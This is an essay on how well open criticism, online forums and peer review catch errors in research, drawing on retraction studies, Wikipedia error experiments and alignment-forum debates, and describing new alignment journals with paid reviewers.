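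Much of the public argument was about credit and conduct. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied rumors among mathematicians about the proof's origins. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a statement on September 11 criticizing the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

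Deolalikar's critics had to understand his proof well enough to find the gap. If Lean accepts a proof, people mainly have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the proof adds no hidden assumptions. That is far less work than reading 166 dense pages, which may explain why mathematicians could trust this result before they understood it. Few claims outside mathematics can be checked this way.

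### Do critical tweets predict retractions?

Researchers have also looked for criticism of ordinary papers on Twitter (now X) from before the papers were retracted. In *Can social media provide early warning of retraction?*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) started with 2,387 articles published in 2019 and later retracted. They matched the tweeted articles with unretracted ones from the same journals with similar numbers of tweets. Two of the researchers then read all 7,188 tweets and marked those that criticized the article itself.

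Of the retracted articles, 8.3 percent had received at least one critical tweet before the retraction, compared with 1.5 percent of the others. The relative gap was wider for heavy criticism, since 1.0 percent of the retracted articles had ten or more critical tweets, compared with 0.1 percent of the others.

The 8.3 percent figure makes tweets look more useful than they are, because it covers only articles with a recorded tweet before retraction, and 712 of the 2,387 retracted articles had one. If the same rate applies to all 712, about 59 drew criticism, or 2.5 percent of all the retracted articles. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the tweet records ended in 2022 and people may have deleted some tweets.

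False alarms are a bigger problem. The study compared retracted articles with a similar number of matched articles, but retraction is rare. The same journals published 213,320 other articles that year that were mentioned in tweets. If 1.5 percent of those drew a critical tweet, there were about 3,200 criticized articles that were not retracted, compared with 59 that were. Only about one in 55 criticized articles was therefore later retracted. The true rate may be higher, since the matched articles probably got more attention than the average tweeted article, and some of the 3,200 may deserve retraction. Even so, a critical tweet is weak evidence that a paper is unsound.

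"Critical" was also a loose category that included sarcasm and mockery as well as specific objections, and the two readers often disagreed about it. Of the 403 tweets that at least one reader marked as critical, both marked only 178 before they discussed their differences. Zheng and colleagues also tried three inexpensive AI models in place of human readers. At best, about half of the tweets a model flagged were ones the humans had judged critical. The models often mistook complaints about news coverage for complaints about the research. Newer models might do better, but the low base rate of critical tweets would still be a problem.

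Other studies find the same general pattern. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers* (2021) compared 2,830 retracted papers with 13,599 similar ones and found more criticism in tweets about the retracted papers. But the retracted papers had also received more attention in the news and on social media after publication. By the time of retraction, people had lost interest in the findings and were mostly discussing the retraction itself. *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) found that, before retraction, tweets about retracted papers contained words such as "plagiarism" and "retract" more often than tweets about unretracted papers.

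It is harder to show that such criticism makes journals act. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that most mentions of papers before their retraction were negative, but that blog mentions seemed to have little influence on how soon journals retracted them. Much-discussed papers also had fewer of the problems that take journals longest to deal with, such as falsified data, so journals might have retracted them sooner in any case. Robin Haunschild and Lutz Bornmann, who studied tweets about retracted COVID-19 papers, wrote on a London School of Economics blog (2021) that tweets can offer hints, which experts then have to evaluate carefully.

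### Planting errors in Wikipedia

The closest equivalent to the BMJ experiments for open readers is a test on Wikipedia, where anyone can remove a mistake as soon as they see it. In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a professor of communication, inserted several false statements, including one that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

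P. D. Magnus, a philosopher, ran a more careful test in November and December 2007. He added invented details to Wikipedia articles about philosophers, including a claim that Karl Popper had lived on a cooperative farm, and waited about 48 hours. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of the invented details, with a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes.

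That fast median covers only the errors that someone caught. *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists what happened to each of Magnus's 36 false statements. Within the time allowed, editors removed 15, flagged another 3 as needing a citation, and left the other 18 unchanged.

Many of the removals also depended on who had made the edit. On three occasions an editor noticed one false statement, looked up what else the same user had changed, and removed two more. One of these editors then caught a further false statement that Magnus had added to test his vigilance. Excluding these seven follow-up removals, editors removed or flagged 11 of the remaining 29 statements, or 38 percent. Editors might eventually have found some of the seven anyway, but the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often readers notice an error from its content. Checking a user's other edits may also help explain why Halavais's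 errors disappeared so quickly.

Editors can remove a false statement without recognizing that it is false. One editor deleted an invented nickname for Martin Heidegger, saying it gave "undue weight to trivial assertion." A true but trivial fact might have been deleted for the same reason. Magnus planted only false statements, so his experiment, like the BMJ trials, can't show how often the critics were wrong.

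Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the study and found "surprisingly similar results," although Wikipedia and its community had changed. The results were less encouraging in a longer test by Gregory Kohs, who put false information into 30 articles. In 63 percent of cases it lasted for weeks or months, according to Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist [Read Responsibly]*. The two sets of results are consistent if most errors that survive the first two days then last for months. Editors who watch recent changes catch many errors immediately, and later readers are much less likely to notice the rest.

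The 38 to 50 percent of errors caught can't be compared with the quarter to a third that BMJ referees reported, because the tasks were too different. An unsourced claim that Hegel ran naked through a house is easier to doubt than a biased method of assigning patients.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember LK-99 and the P ≠ NP proof because they attracted critics. Suppose 1,000 papers each contain a serious error, and 20 of them become famous enough to attract a crowd, which finds the errors in 18 within a month. The other 980 get no competent critical reading. Someone who knew only the famous cases would conclude that open criticism catches 90 percent of serious errors in a month, when it has caught 1.8 percent. These numbers are invented, but the tweet study also suggests that many flawed papers get little public attention, since 70 percent of its retracted articles had no recorded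 tweet before the retraction.

Lists of famous cases also leave out sound papers that a hostile crowd discredited. Wrong criticism rarely becomes well known unless someone later vindicates the paper. We can therefore learn from the success stories how fast open criticism can be, but very little about how often it is right.

In each case, other people could test the claim by following a proof, comparing images or mixing a few cheap ingredients. The material they needed was available, the claim mattered enough for them to drop other work, and many of them were qualified to judge it. Where one of these conditions was missing, public criticism did worse. The MIT preprint had plenty of readers but no data they could examine. Apple's puzzles had data and readers, but the conclusion depended partly on what people meant by "reasoning". Authors can share their data and make testable claims, but they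 have much less control over whether qualified people take an interest.

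## Do forums reward rhetoric and leave wrong claims in place?

Public criticism depends on someone choosing to read a work closely and write down what is wrong with it. In 2006 the journal *Nature* tested how many scientists would do this if invited. From June to September, its editors asked authors whose papers had passed the first screening to post them online for signed comments, while referees reviewed the same papers in the usual way. Authors agreed for only 71 of the 1,369 papers, or 5 percent (Campbell 2006, *Report of Nature's peer review trial*).

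Of those 71 papers, 33 received no comments. The other 38 received 92 in total, with 49 on eight papers and one or two on each of the remaining 30. Comments were sparse even though the journal sent out email alerts, promoted the trial on its home page, and had editors write to scientists who might be interested. Research Information's *Scientists are reluctant to join in with open peer review* reports traffic of 5,600 page views a week.

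The editors rated every comment from 1 (actively unhelpful) to 5 (influenced the decision beyond what the referees had said). The average was 1.8 for technical value and 2.6 for remarks on context and significance. Four comments got a 4 and none got a 5. But of the 14 authors who had received comments and answered a survey, ten found them at least somewhat useful.

David Schoppik, a neuroscientist, explained under Campbell's report why he hadn't contributed. He had read two of the papers hoping to comment and was happy to criticize their authors openly. He gave up because a comment worth posting would have taken far longer than reading the paper, and nobody had told him whether it would count for anything.

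Editors also sent all 71 papers to at least two referees, because finding referees is their job. This gives formal review a large advantage in coverage, but only for papers that get past the editors, who at *Nature* rejected about 60 percent of submissions without review. The trial probably made open comment look worse than it is, because commenters knew that referees were already reviewing the papers, and *Nature* took each paper down once the referees had reported. Fox News' *Scientific Journal Nature Ends Online Peer Review Process* quotes the journal's warning that the trial "was not a controlled experiment."

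Preprints don't do much better. Fewer than one in ten papers on bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology, had a comment on the site in its early years. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* (Malički, Costello and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,983 preprints that had exactly one comment each. Preprint authors wrote 31 percent of these comments on their own papers, mostly to announce that a journal had published them. Of the comments from other people, 42 percent contained praise, 17 percent contained criticism and 12 percent were full reviews. Scientists may instead send criticism by email or post it on social media, which these counts would miss.

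Forums' coverage is uneven too, even though people go there to argue. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, complained that his Alignment Forum post about a theorem on safe AI agents had received 22 upvotes and one comment. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) wrote plainly about a question many people were already debating, and his post reached a score of 170 on the EA Forum. Two posts can't establish a pattern, but Cohen's shows that a difficult proof can get as little attention on a forum as an ordinary preprint does.

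### How a wrong post can rise

A wrong claim could get many upvotes on a forum without anyone acting in bad faith. Reading a post takes ten minutes and voting on it takes a second, but checking its main calculation may take a day. Most voters therefore haven't checked. They reward what they can judge quickly, such as whether the post is clear, confident and interesting.

Suppose 200 members read a post and 60 of them upvote it because they like it. Ten others check the calculation, find that it is wrong and downvote the post. The post scores 50, although everyone who checked it found the mistake. The forum then ranks it higher because of that score, so more people read it without checking it.

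The ten critics have little to gain from writing up what they found. Correcting someone else's arithmetic is dull, takes hours and usually earns less karma than posting a new idea. If one of them posts a correction anyway, the author can ignore it. No editor will attach a notice to the post, so a reader who stops before the comments won't learn of the problem.

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, votes from members with high karma count for more. This helps correct errors if those members are more careful, but hurts if they share the author's assumptions. Members can also vote separately on whether they like a comment and whether they agree with it, so a comment's karma isn't meant to measure agreement. A good objection can rise to the top of the comments, directly below the post, which is a more prominent position than critics of a journal article usually get.

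Journals also reward attractive claims. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that referees lower their standards for interesting results, and *Science* published the arsenic paper. A machine-learning researcher who defended academic publishing in a LessWrong comment also complained that people often write papers to impress a reviewer rather than to make clear what they achieved. But referees, unlike forum voters, have agreed to look for faults before giving a verdict.

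### Do votes track accuracy?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether karma on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum tracks accuracy. Claims that voting there rewards rhetoric, or that it picks out good work, rest on personal experience and evidence from other websites.

Some of that evidence is good. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment with more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site. They randomly gave new comments an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to upvote a comment that had the artificial upvote, and such comments finished with scores 25 percent higher on average. Because the assignment was random, quality can't explain the difference. Readers mostly corrected the artificial downvotes, so the bias favored comments that started with an upvote.

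This matters for one of Cohen's arguments. He cites the finding that the average of people's estimates becomes more accurate as the group grows. Averaging works best when people's errors are independent. If people can see the running total before they vote, a hundred votes may contain much less information than a hundred separate judgments.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) come closer to testing accuracy in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* They examined security-related code on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. They classified 785 answers as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

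Voters on Stack Overflow can easily see whether code runs, but most can't easily see whether an attacker could exploit it, so they probably voted on whether it ran. Older answers may also have had more time to collect votes and to become unsafe, so the study doesn't show that voters prefer insecure code. It does show that a high score can be a poor guide to a property that takes expertise to assess, and many claims about AI alignment also take expertise to assess.

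Alignment forums may do better than Stack Overflow because some of their voters are specialists, or worse because nobody can test an argument about future AI by running it, as they can with code. Someone could check this by comparing scores with accuracy for posts whose forecasts have known outcomes or whose mathematics an independent expert could verify.

### Two cases for referees

Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, argued that forum comments and votes don't serve the purpose of peer review. He was writing on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He suggests several reasons. Commenters usually aren't experts. They can't stop publication, so authors take them less seriously than referees. If an author and a commenter still disagree six replies into a thread, the post stands, nobody reads the exchange, and everyone knows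 this in advance. Members also take for granted some claims that nobody has defended to outsiders' satisfaction.

Cohen describes how such a claim could become accepted. Someone writes a post that makes it feel intuitive, and readers call it worth looking into. Other people hear this from so many sources that they start to think the claim is probably true. Researchers then begin projects that assume it. His example is the belief that a very advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably kill everyone. Cohen thinks this is false and says that no peer-reviewed paper or academic book defends it.

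He acknowledges that he hasn't shown that much of the unreviewed work in AI safety is wrong. He argues mainly that people should defer to conventional wisdom about institutions, because many people have tried to design good ones and almost every academic field has settled on peer review. But Baldwin found that refereeing spread partly because scientists needed to look accountable to Congress, which has nothing to do with catching errors.

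Cohen also uses "peer review" broadly. He counts a work as reviewed if everyone with the expertise to understand it agrees that it is correct, so that general relativity qualifies. A forum could meet that standard if the relevant experts read it and agreed. His case against forums therefore depends mostly on who reads them.

The most upvoted comment under Cohen's own post said that he had oversold his theorem, partly because it required a human mentor with access to the truth about the universe. Cohen replied that the theorem did not assume this, and that the mentor could be a two-year-old. The commenter added a note that Cohen disputed the point, but stood by the comment. Cohen was mystified that people had upvoted errors so easy to check. He did accept part of the commenter's broader complaint, agreeing that the agent in his theorem would be impractical to build. Readers of the thread can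 see both positions and the note, which is more than most journals would show them, but they can't learn from the votes who was right about the mentor.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a related argument in June 2023 on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He objects that effective altruists publish much of their most central work on blogs and forums run by people who share their views. The readers who respond are rarely specialists and have no power to demand changes. They usually respond under their own names, which he thinks gives them a strong reason to go easy on authors whose friends and funders may be reading. He says he spends about four hours on a blog post, which nobody vets, and about four months on a paper, which goes through intensive review.

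Thorstad offers more evidence than Cohen does. He cites a survey in which 93 percent of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and a study of four leading economics journals in which papers that referees recommended more strongly later received more citations. But the researchers surveyed had built their careers under peer review, and citations measure influence rather than correctness. In the replication projects, papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded.

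His worry about names is reasonable, but forums address it by allowing pseudonyms. He is also wrong to say that comments come too late to change a manuscript, because an author can edit a forum post at any time, though nothing makes an author do so.

### The case for comments

A researcher who commented on Thorstad's post reported a different experience. Other authors had cited the preprint of the researcher's paper 97 times and the peer-reviewed version 7 times. Referees and LessWrong members had both criticized the paper, and neither set of comments was better in every way. But the criticism the researcher considered most important, that the growth the paper measured was faster than exponential, had appeared only on LessWrong and Twitter. This is one researcher's account of a single paper.

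A former neuroscientist who now publishes on LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas." He argued that readers of a blog post get far more analysis per week because experts discuss posts in public but journal articles in private. Another researcher, who works on the brain and AI, has published no peer-reviewed papers on the subject but believes that far more neuroscientists know his ideas than would if he had spent the time writing papers. When discussing a published paper with its author, he has sometimes heard that he might be the first person to have read it in detail, apart from the referees and the author's own circle.

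His method takes unusual initiative, as a colleague who publishes in both journals and forums pointed out in reply. The colleague says he has to think more clearly for reviewed work. He also thinks it is easy to believe you are making progress when you are repeating something you haven't read, which referees would quickly notice.

Some alignment researchers doubt that forum members examine work closely enough to do a referee's job. Rohin Shah wrote on LessWrong that commenters there don't seem very good at engaging with the details of posts, and that most don't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper. He expected that forum members reviewing alignment research would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing at all. Another member agreed that academic referees judge both a work's importance and its details, while forum members mostly discuss its importance.

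Shah's comments also suggest a reason. He gives detailed feedback, but usually to authors in private. Making it public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. Some of the best criticism of alignment research may therefore help the researchers who receive it but never appear on a forum, where later readers could see it.

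Someone replied to Shah that reviewers don't need to be better thinkers than the author, only to make different mistakes. He accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. Outsiders' mistakes would differ most from the author's, but outsiders often can't follow the posts. A LessWrong member who had shown some posts to people in machine learning said one reaction was roughly "I can't even say it is wrong."

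### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. A technical supplement by Eli Lifland and others described the model behind the dates. The model forecast when an AI would outperform the best human programmers. The scenario was vivid and widely read, but few of its readers probably opened the supplement.

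Eleven weeks later a physicist who writes under the name titotal posted a long critique, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models," after reading the model's code and documentation. A central target was the assumption, in one version of the model, that each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can handle takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05, and an infinite number of doublings takes 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The model would therefore predict that AI could handle tasks of unlimited length within about four years, almost regardless of how capable it was at the start. Titotal thought AI 2027 gave little justification for such a powerful assumption, and also found that a graph its team had circulated didn't match the curves the model produced.

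Lifland had looked over a draft of the critique before titotal posted it. He replied in the comments, for himself and Kokotajlo, that it had identified some mistakes and failures of communication, most of which they would fix. They paid titotal a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did. They attributed the change mainly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, so it can't be credited entirely to titotal's critique.

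In one respect, this case counts against the idea that forums reward rhetoric. LessWrong members gave a very long and technical critique a high score, although many of them were sympathetic to the scenario, and the scenario's authors paid for the critique. But the critique had a famous target and a combative title. Equally careful work on an obscure model would probably have found few readers. The case also shows the limits of a forum when the original is published elsewhere. The scenario's website has no comment section, so people who read it there depend on its authors to tell them about the objections.

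### Ord's estimate

On October 20, 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published an essay on his website about reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which an AI model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The essay also appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Ord argued that more RL brings surprisingly small gains. He said most of the benefit comes from enabling the model to reason at greater length, which the company must pay for every time someone uses the model.

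Ord's numbers come largely from two charts that OpenAI had published without figures on the horizontal axes. He estimated from the spacing that each chart covered a hundredfold increase in computing power. Using 100 times as much computing power for reasoning raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line was about half as steep, so matching the larger gain would take two successive hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times as much RL. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times as much ordinary pre-training improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much reasoning. Since RL needs the square of the increase that reasoning needs, matching that would take 1,000 × 1,000, or a million times as much RL.

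Readers discussed the essay on both forums before the end of October. Much of the EA Forum thread was about whether a philosopher should spend his time on such questions, which is the kind of discussion Shah complained about. The comments on LessWrong were more searching. A commenter named Jacob found what he called a subtle mathematical error in *How Well Does RL Scale*. Ord had linked the poor returns to RL giving a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing. Jacob pointed out that a constant handicap shifts the whole line sideways, so it can't explain a difference in slope.

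Ord replied that he had meant a looser connection, but agreed that his explanation wasn't quite right and proposed a better one. In one published training run, the model's answers grew steadily longer, so each step took more computing than the last. Total computing then rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computing allows only ten times the steps, which would halve the slope. Jacob checked this and agreed, but guessed that the overall penalty was smaller than Ord had estimated. On Jacob's figures, RL would need to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, instead of a million, to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training.

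Few referees could have improved on this exchange, but the forum version of Ord's essay still gives the original explanation. Ord also told another commenter that his line about RL "nearing its effective limit" came across "a bit stronger than I intended," but that line is still there too. Another correction was wrong. A commenter told Ord that scaling RL by 100 and reasoning by 10,000 made a ratio of 1 to 3 in powers of ten, when Ord's figure of 1 to 2 was correct.

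Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is a detailed reply from outside the forums, published on February 16, almost four months after the essay. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress. The reply agreed with much of Ord's analysis but argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The reply also called the evidence on RL thin, because Ord had read slopes from a few points on unlabeled charts. In small experiments, one RL method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable tests. If better methods doubled the slope Ord measured, his factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

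The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) shows that organized review was no quicker. The Unjournal commissions experts to evaluate research publicly. In April 2026, six months after the essay appeared, it was still asking its advisers whether to evaluate the essay. It noted that nobody had independently audited Ord's chain of numbers, and that new research had since changed what was known. A full evaluation might have been more thorough than the LessWrong comments, but by then it would have partly addressed a question that the field had moved on from.

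Anyone who reads the essay on the forums can scroll down to Jacob's objection and Ord's answer, but as of the end of August 2026, the version on Ord's own website still had no correction notice at the top.

### An objection that took years

Some objections take much longer to surface. In "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities," posted on LessWrong in 2019, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximizing expected utility will follow strategies that leave it worse off by its own standards. Expected utility is the average value an agent places on the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The idea was influential because it suggested that any sufficiently capable AI would act like a single-minded maximizer. Shah had already questioned in 2018 whether this conclusion followed, but most people took the mathematical claim for granted.

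In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the mathematical claim in a post called "There are no coherence theorems." He argued that the theorems people cited don't prove it, because they assume that the agent can rank every pair of options. For example, an agent might prefer a trip to Paris with a $10 voucher to the same trip without one, but have no preference between either of these and a trip to Rome. It might swap Paris with the voucher for Rome, then swap Rome for Paris without the voucher, and end up with less than it started with. Its preferences don't fit the utility model, but it can still avoid this loss by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already given up.

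Yudkowsky objected in the comments that agents also do badly when they pass up free gains, and he and Thornley traded examples without agreeing. Other members later argued that an agent with such gaps in its preferences would have reason to fill them. Thornley's post showed that the original argument needed an assumption that its readers had mostly overlooked, but it didn't settle how advanced AI would behave.

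This case supports Cohen and Thorstad more than the other two cases do. Decision theorists had studied preferences with gaps since at least the 1960s, so a specialist referee might well have raised the problem before publication. On LessWrong, it took almost four years for someone with that background to write a post about it. But Thornley listed academic papers as well as forum posts that made the claim, so formal review hadn't reliably stopped it either.

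Yudkowsky's post still contains its original argument. LessWrong ends each post's page with a list of later posts that link to it, so a curious reader can find Thornley's objection, but only after the whole argument.

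## What has the alignment field tried?

AI alignment researchers have tried several ways of getting their work reviewed, beginning with the AI Alignment Forum, which the developers of LessWrong launched in October 2018 as a single online hub for the field. The developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but they now preferred a website because it could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review."

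At first, only about 50 to 100 researchers could post and comment on the Alignment Forum. Everything they wrote there was also copied to LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Forum members could promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum. This let specialists talk among themselves without shutting out newcomers.

The developers were probably right about speed, but "comprehensive" is harder to defend. Before the launch, they surveyed 34 people they had invited to test the site. The respondents predicted that together they would write about one post and 3.2 comments a day, or roughly three comments per post. A journal paper gets about as many referee reports, but most comments are much shorter. The AI Alignment Forum's About page also equates peer review with "distributed rating of quality," which in practice means voting, and an author can't learn from a vote what is wrong.

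Nobody seems to have tested the Forum's founding claim by comparing its reviews with a journal's. One of the developers later wrote that he had neglected the site's design for quite a while and that it wasn't working very well.

### The case for a journal

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, posted *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021) on the Alignment Forum a little over two years after the site opened. He said that posts there rarely got feedback as deep as a referee's report, and that the best criticism was in private Google documents. He thought machine-learning conferences provided useful reviews, but doubted that their referees would focus on what mattered for alignment. He also said that some important alignment papers were hard to publish at those conferences.

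Shimi's proposed journal would have an editor from each of the big alignment groups and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of the field. Authors would explain how their work helped to align AI and submit a separate document about any dangers of publishing it. Shimi wanted to publish the reviews and name the reviewers, because he thought anonymity was impossible in a small field. By the end of his PhD, he could often tell who had reviewed his papers. He admitted that named reviewers might be too polite about a friend's bad paper but, unlike Thorstad, he trusted alignment researchers to be honest with each other.

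Several commenters thought a new journal would lack prestige. One predicted that it would start with no more standing than minor journals that did little for their authors' careers. Another had heard safety researchers say that a paper in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence was probably not worth reading. The first critic thought the balance might change within three years, but only if, among other things, at least 20 great papers a year were failing to get into the top AI venues. He guessed that the number was then about two.

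David Manheim, who had published in specialist journals, urged the field to keep using existing academic outlets. He said they offered robust review, and that preprints and conferences let researchers build on each other's work faster than a journal would. He thought a separate journal might isolate alignment researchers from the rest of AI and make academic careers harder for them. If someone did start one, he recommended an overlay journal, which reviews papers already on a preprint site. He also thought it far-fetched that a journal would review work more deeply than people on the Forum did. Shimi disagreed, and both relied only on personal experience.

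Shimi then suggested a smaller experiment in which Forum members would use a token to request a review of their own post and earn one by reviewing someone else's. During 2021 he and two colleagues, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, tried something simpler, picking a few Forum posts and publishing long reviews of them. One was of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute," in which Daniel Kokotajlo considered what researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power. The reviews examined posts much more closely than ordinary comments do, but three volunteers could not review every post on the Forum.

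### LessWrong's annual review

Every year since 2019, LessWrong members have nominated posts from an earlier year, reviewed some of them and voted on the most valuable. When posts from 2021 came up, the LessWrong team appealed specifically to alignment researchers, because many people had told the team that the field needed more review. The nominations included 88 posts, and the team especially wanted careful reviews of the leading alignment posts, since people would keep reading them for years and might base new research on them.

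After a year or more, readers have a better idea of which posts led anywhere, but waiting that long makes it harder to catch mistakes before others build on them. One participant suggested that detailed checks are more useful soon after publication, and judgments of importance a couple of years later. Reviewers also choose what to review, so a nominated post may not get an expert reader. Shah expressed his doubts about forum members as reviewers in response to this appeal.

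Another researcher in the same discussion wanted a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers in about a week and deliver first reviews in about two weeks. He said four months counted as fast at existing venues.

### ILIAD's first issue

The first attempt at a journal was much slower. About 120 people attended ILIAD, an alignment conference held in Berkeley, California, in August and September 2024. Its organizers wanted to publish conceptual and mathematical work that didn't suit machine-learning conferences, and they had heard several warnings that a journal was an enormous amount of work.

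ILIAD (2025) reported that the first issue of its *Proceedings* contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organizers called this "silly" and said two months should be the maximum, a limit they stated only afterward. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organizers had no experience running reviews, had other priorities, and found it hard to apply a consistent standard.

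They were still satisfied, because they had received enough good submissions. Random assignment also ensured that every paper got readers, which a forum doesn't guarantee. But a reader who can't follow a proof is unlikely to find a mistake in it. Eight months is within the range Elton gives for ordinary journals, so authors got a slow process without referees chosen for their expertise, which is supposed to justify the wait.

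### Paid reviews at ODYSSEY

The organizers changed several things for the second issue, which accompanied ILIAD's August 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. They planned to post manuscripts publicly during review and accept unsolicited reviews from anyone. Reviewers would be anonymous at first and would discuss each paper privately with its authors. They would earn about $200 for a review the editor judged useful and about $400 for one judged excellent, whether or not it was favorable. The organizers aimed to finish within two months.

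They also introduced the reviewer abstract, a short public assessment of an accepted paper, written by a reviewer for its readers. It appears beside the authors' own abstract, and the reviewer earned another $100 for writing it. The instructions suggested 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Reviewers were to describe faults explicitly rather than just call something weak, and to avoid an overall verdict so that readers could judge for themselves.

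For example, in his decision theory paper "Communication & Trust," Abram Demski tried to prove that agents following a certain theory would have no reason to replace it with another. He wrote in his abstract that earlier results were unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions. Daniel Herrmann warned in the reviewer abstract that the new theorems did too. He also explained that Demski's way of distinguishing one agent from another fits some decision theories better than others, which limits how well the framework can be used to judge between them. A reader who saw only Demski's abstract would probably have expected a more general result.

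The organizers of the Alignment Journal, a newer project that grew partly out of ILIAD, published this example and described how ODYSSEY had gone. Each paper cost about $850, which covered an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the reviewer abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the reviewer abstracts, though the organizers had worried there would be.

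These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about the effect of payment. The organizers reported them before paying anyone or surveying the participants, and acknowledged that the conference deadline might explain the prompt reports. They had also changed several things at once, so if the reviews were better than in the first issue, asking people who understood the subject may have mattered more than the money.

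### How the Alignment Journal works

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the managing editors of a new alignment journal, announced it in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026). They want to combine a forum's speed with a good journal's careful reading and official standing. Eight senior editors decide on papers, usually with help from another editor who runs each paper's review.

Authors must first post the paper under their names on a standard preprint site, so other researchers can read and criticize it while the journal reviews it. Reviewers can therefore always find out who wrote a paper. The organizers say that hiding authors' names seems hopeless now that AI models can help guess them.

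An editor then decides whether to send the paper out for review. For this stage, the Alignment Journal is developing an AI system that looks for significant problems an editor can verify. If it proves accurate enough, the system may eventually return flawed papers to their authors before an editor sees them. The authors could resubmit after considering the criticisms and fixing any real problems.

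Papers that pass this stage appear on the journal's website, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. Editors still choose the reviewers and also search for candidates themselves, using suggestions from AI models. They will usually invite at most one author-suggested reviewer. Like a forum, this system brings in people who care about a paper, but the editor can turn away anyone who isn't qualified.

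The reviewers, authors and editor then discuss the paper in what the organizers compare to a private internet forum. The organizers believe public reviews make people less honest and more combative. Reviewers may use AI tools but must disclose it, and they are responsible for any mistakes the tools make. The journal may also give them a report from a specialized AI service, which costs about $30 to $50. Reviewers would see it only after filing their own reports, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions. AI reports may add something, but they rarely seem decisive. When an AI conference tried them on nearly 23,000 submissions, only 13.8 percent of surveyed reviewers said the AI's report had changed their evaluation.

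Reviewers will probably earn between $500 and $2,000. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 per page, and this amount doubles if the review is excellent. The reviewer gets another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

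The organizers think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, a small sum next to the $50,000 to $200,000 they say it costs to produce a typical American research paper. They also warn that editors might reward their friends and that reviewers might argue about how an editor rated their work. Most government researchers and many foreign students aren't allowed to take the money, though they could have the journal donate it to a charity.

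If the editors accept a paper, one reviewer writes the reviewer abstract. Authors don't have to endorse it, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree with the reviewers and editors on the wording. The journal names the reviewers of accepted papers by default.

Unlike accepted papers, rejected papers get no reviewer abstract, which is a weakness in the plan. The preprint stays online, while the objections that led to its rejection stay confidential. An alert reader may notice that the journal listed a paper and never published it, but won't learn whether it was rejected or withdrawn, or why. The organizers have tentatively said that reviewers may adapt their own comments and post them elsewhere. A reviewer who does so would help readers avoid a flawed paper, but would earn nothing for the extra work and might make an enemy.

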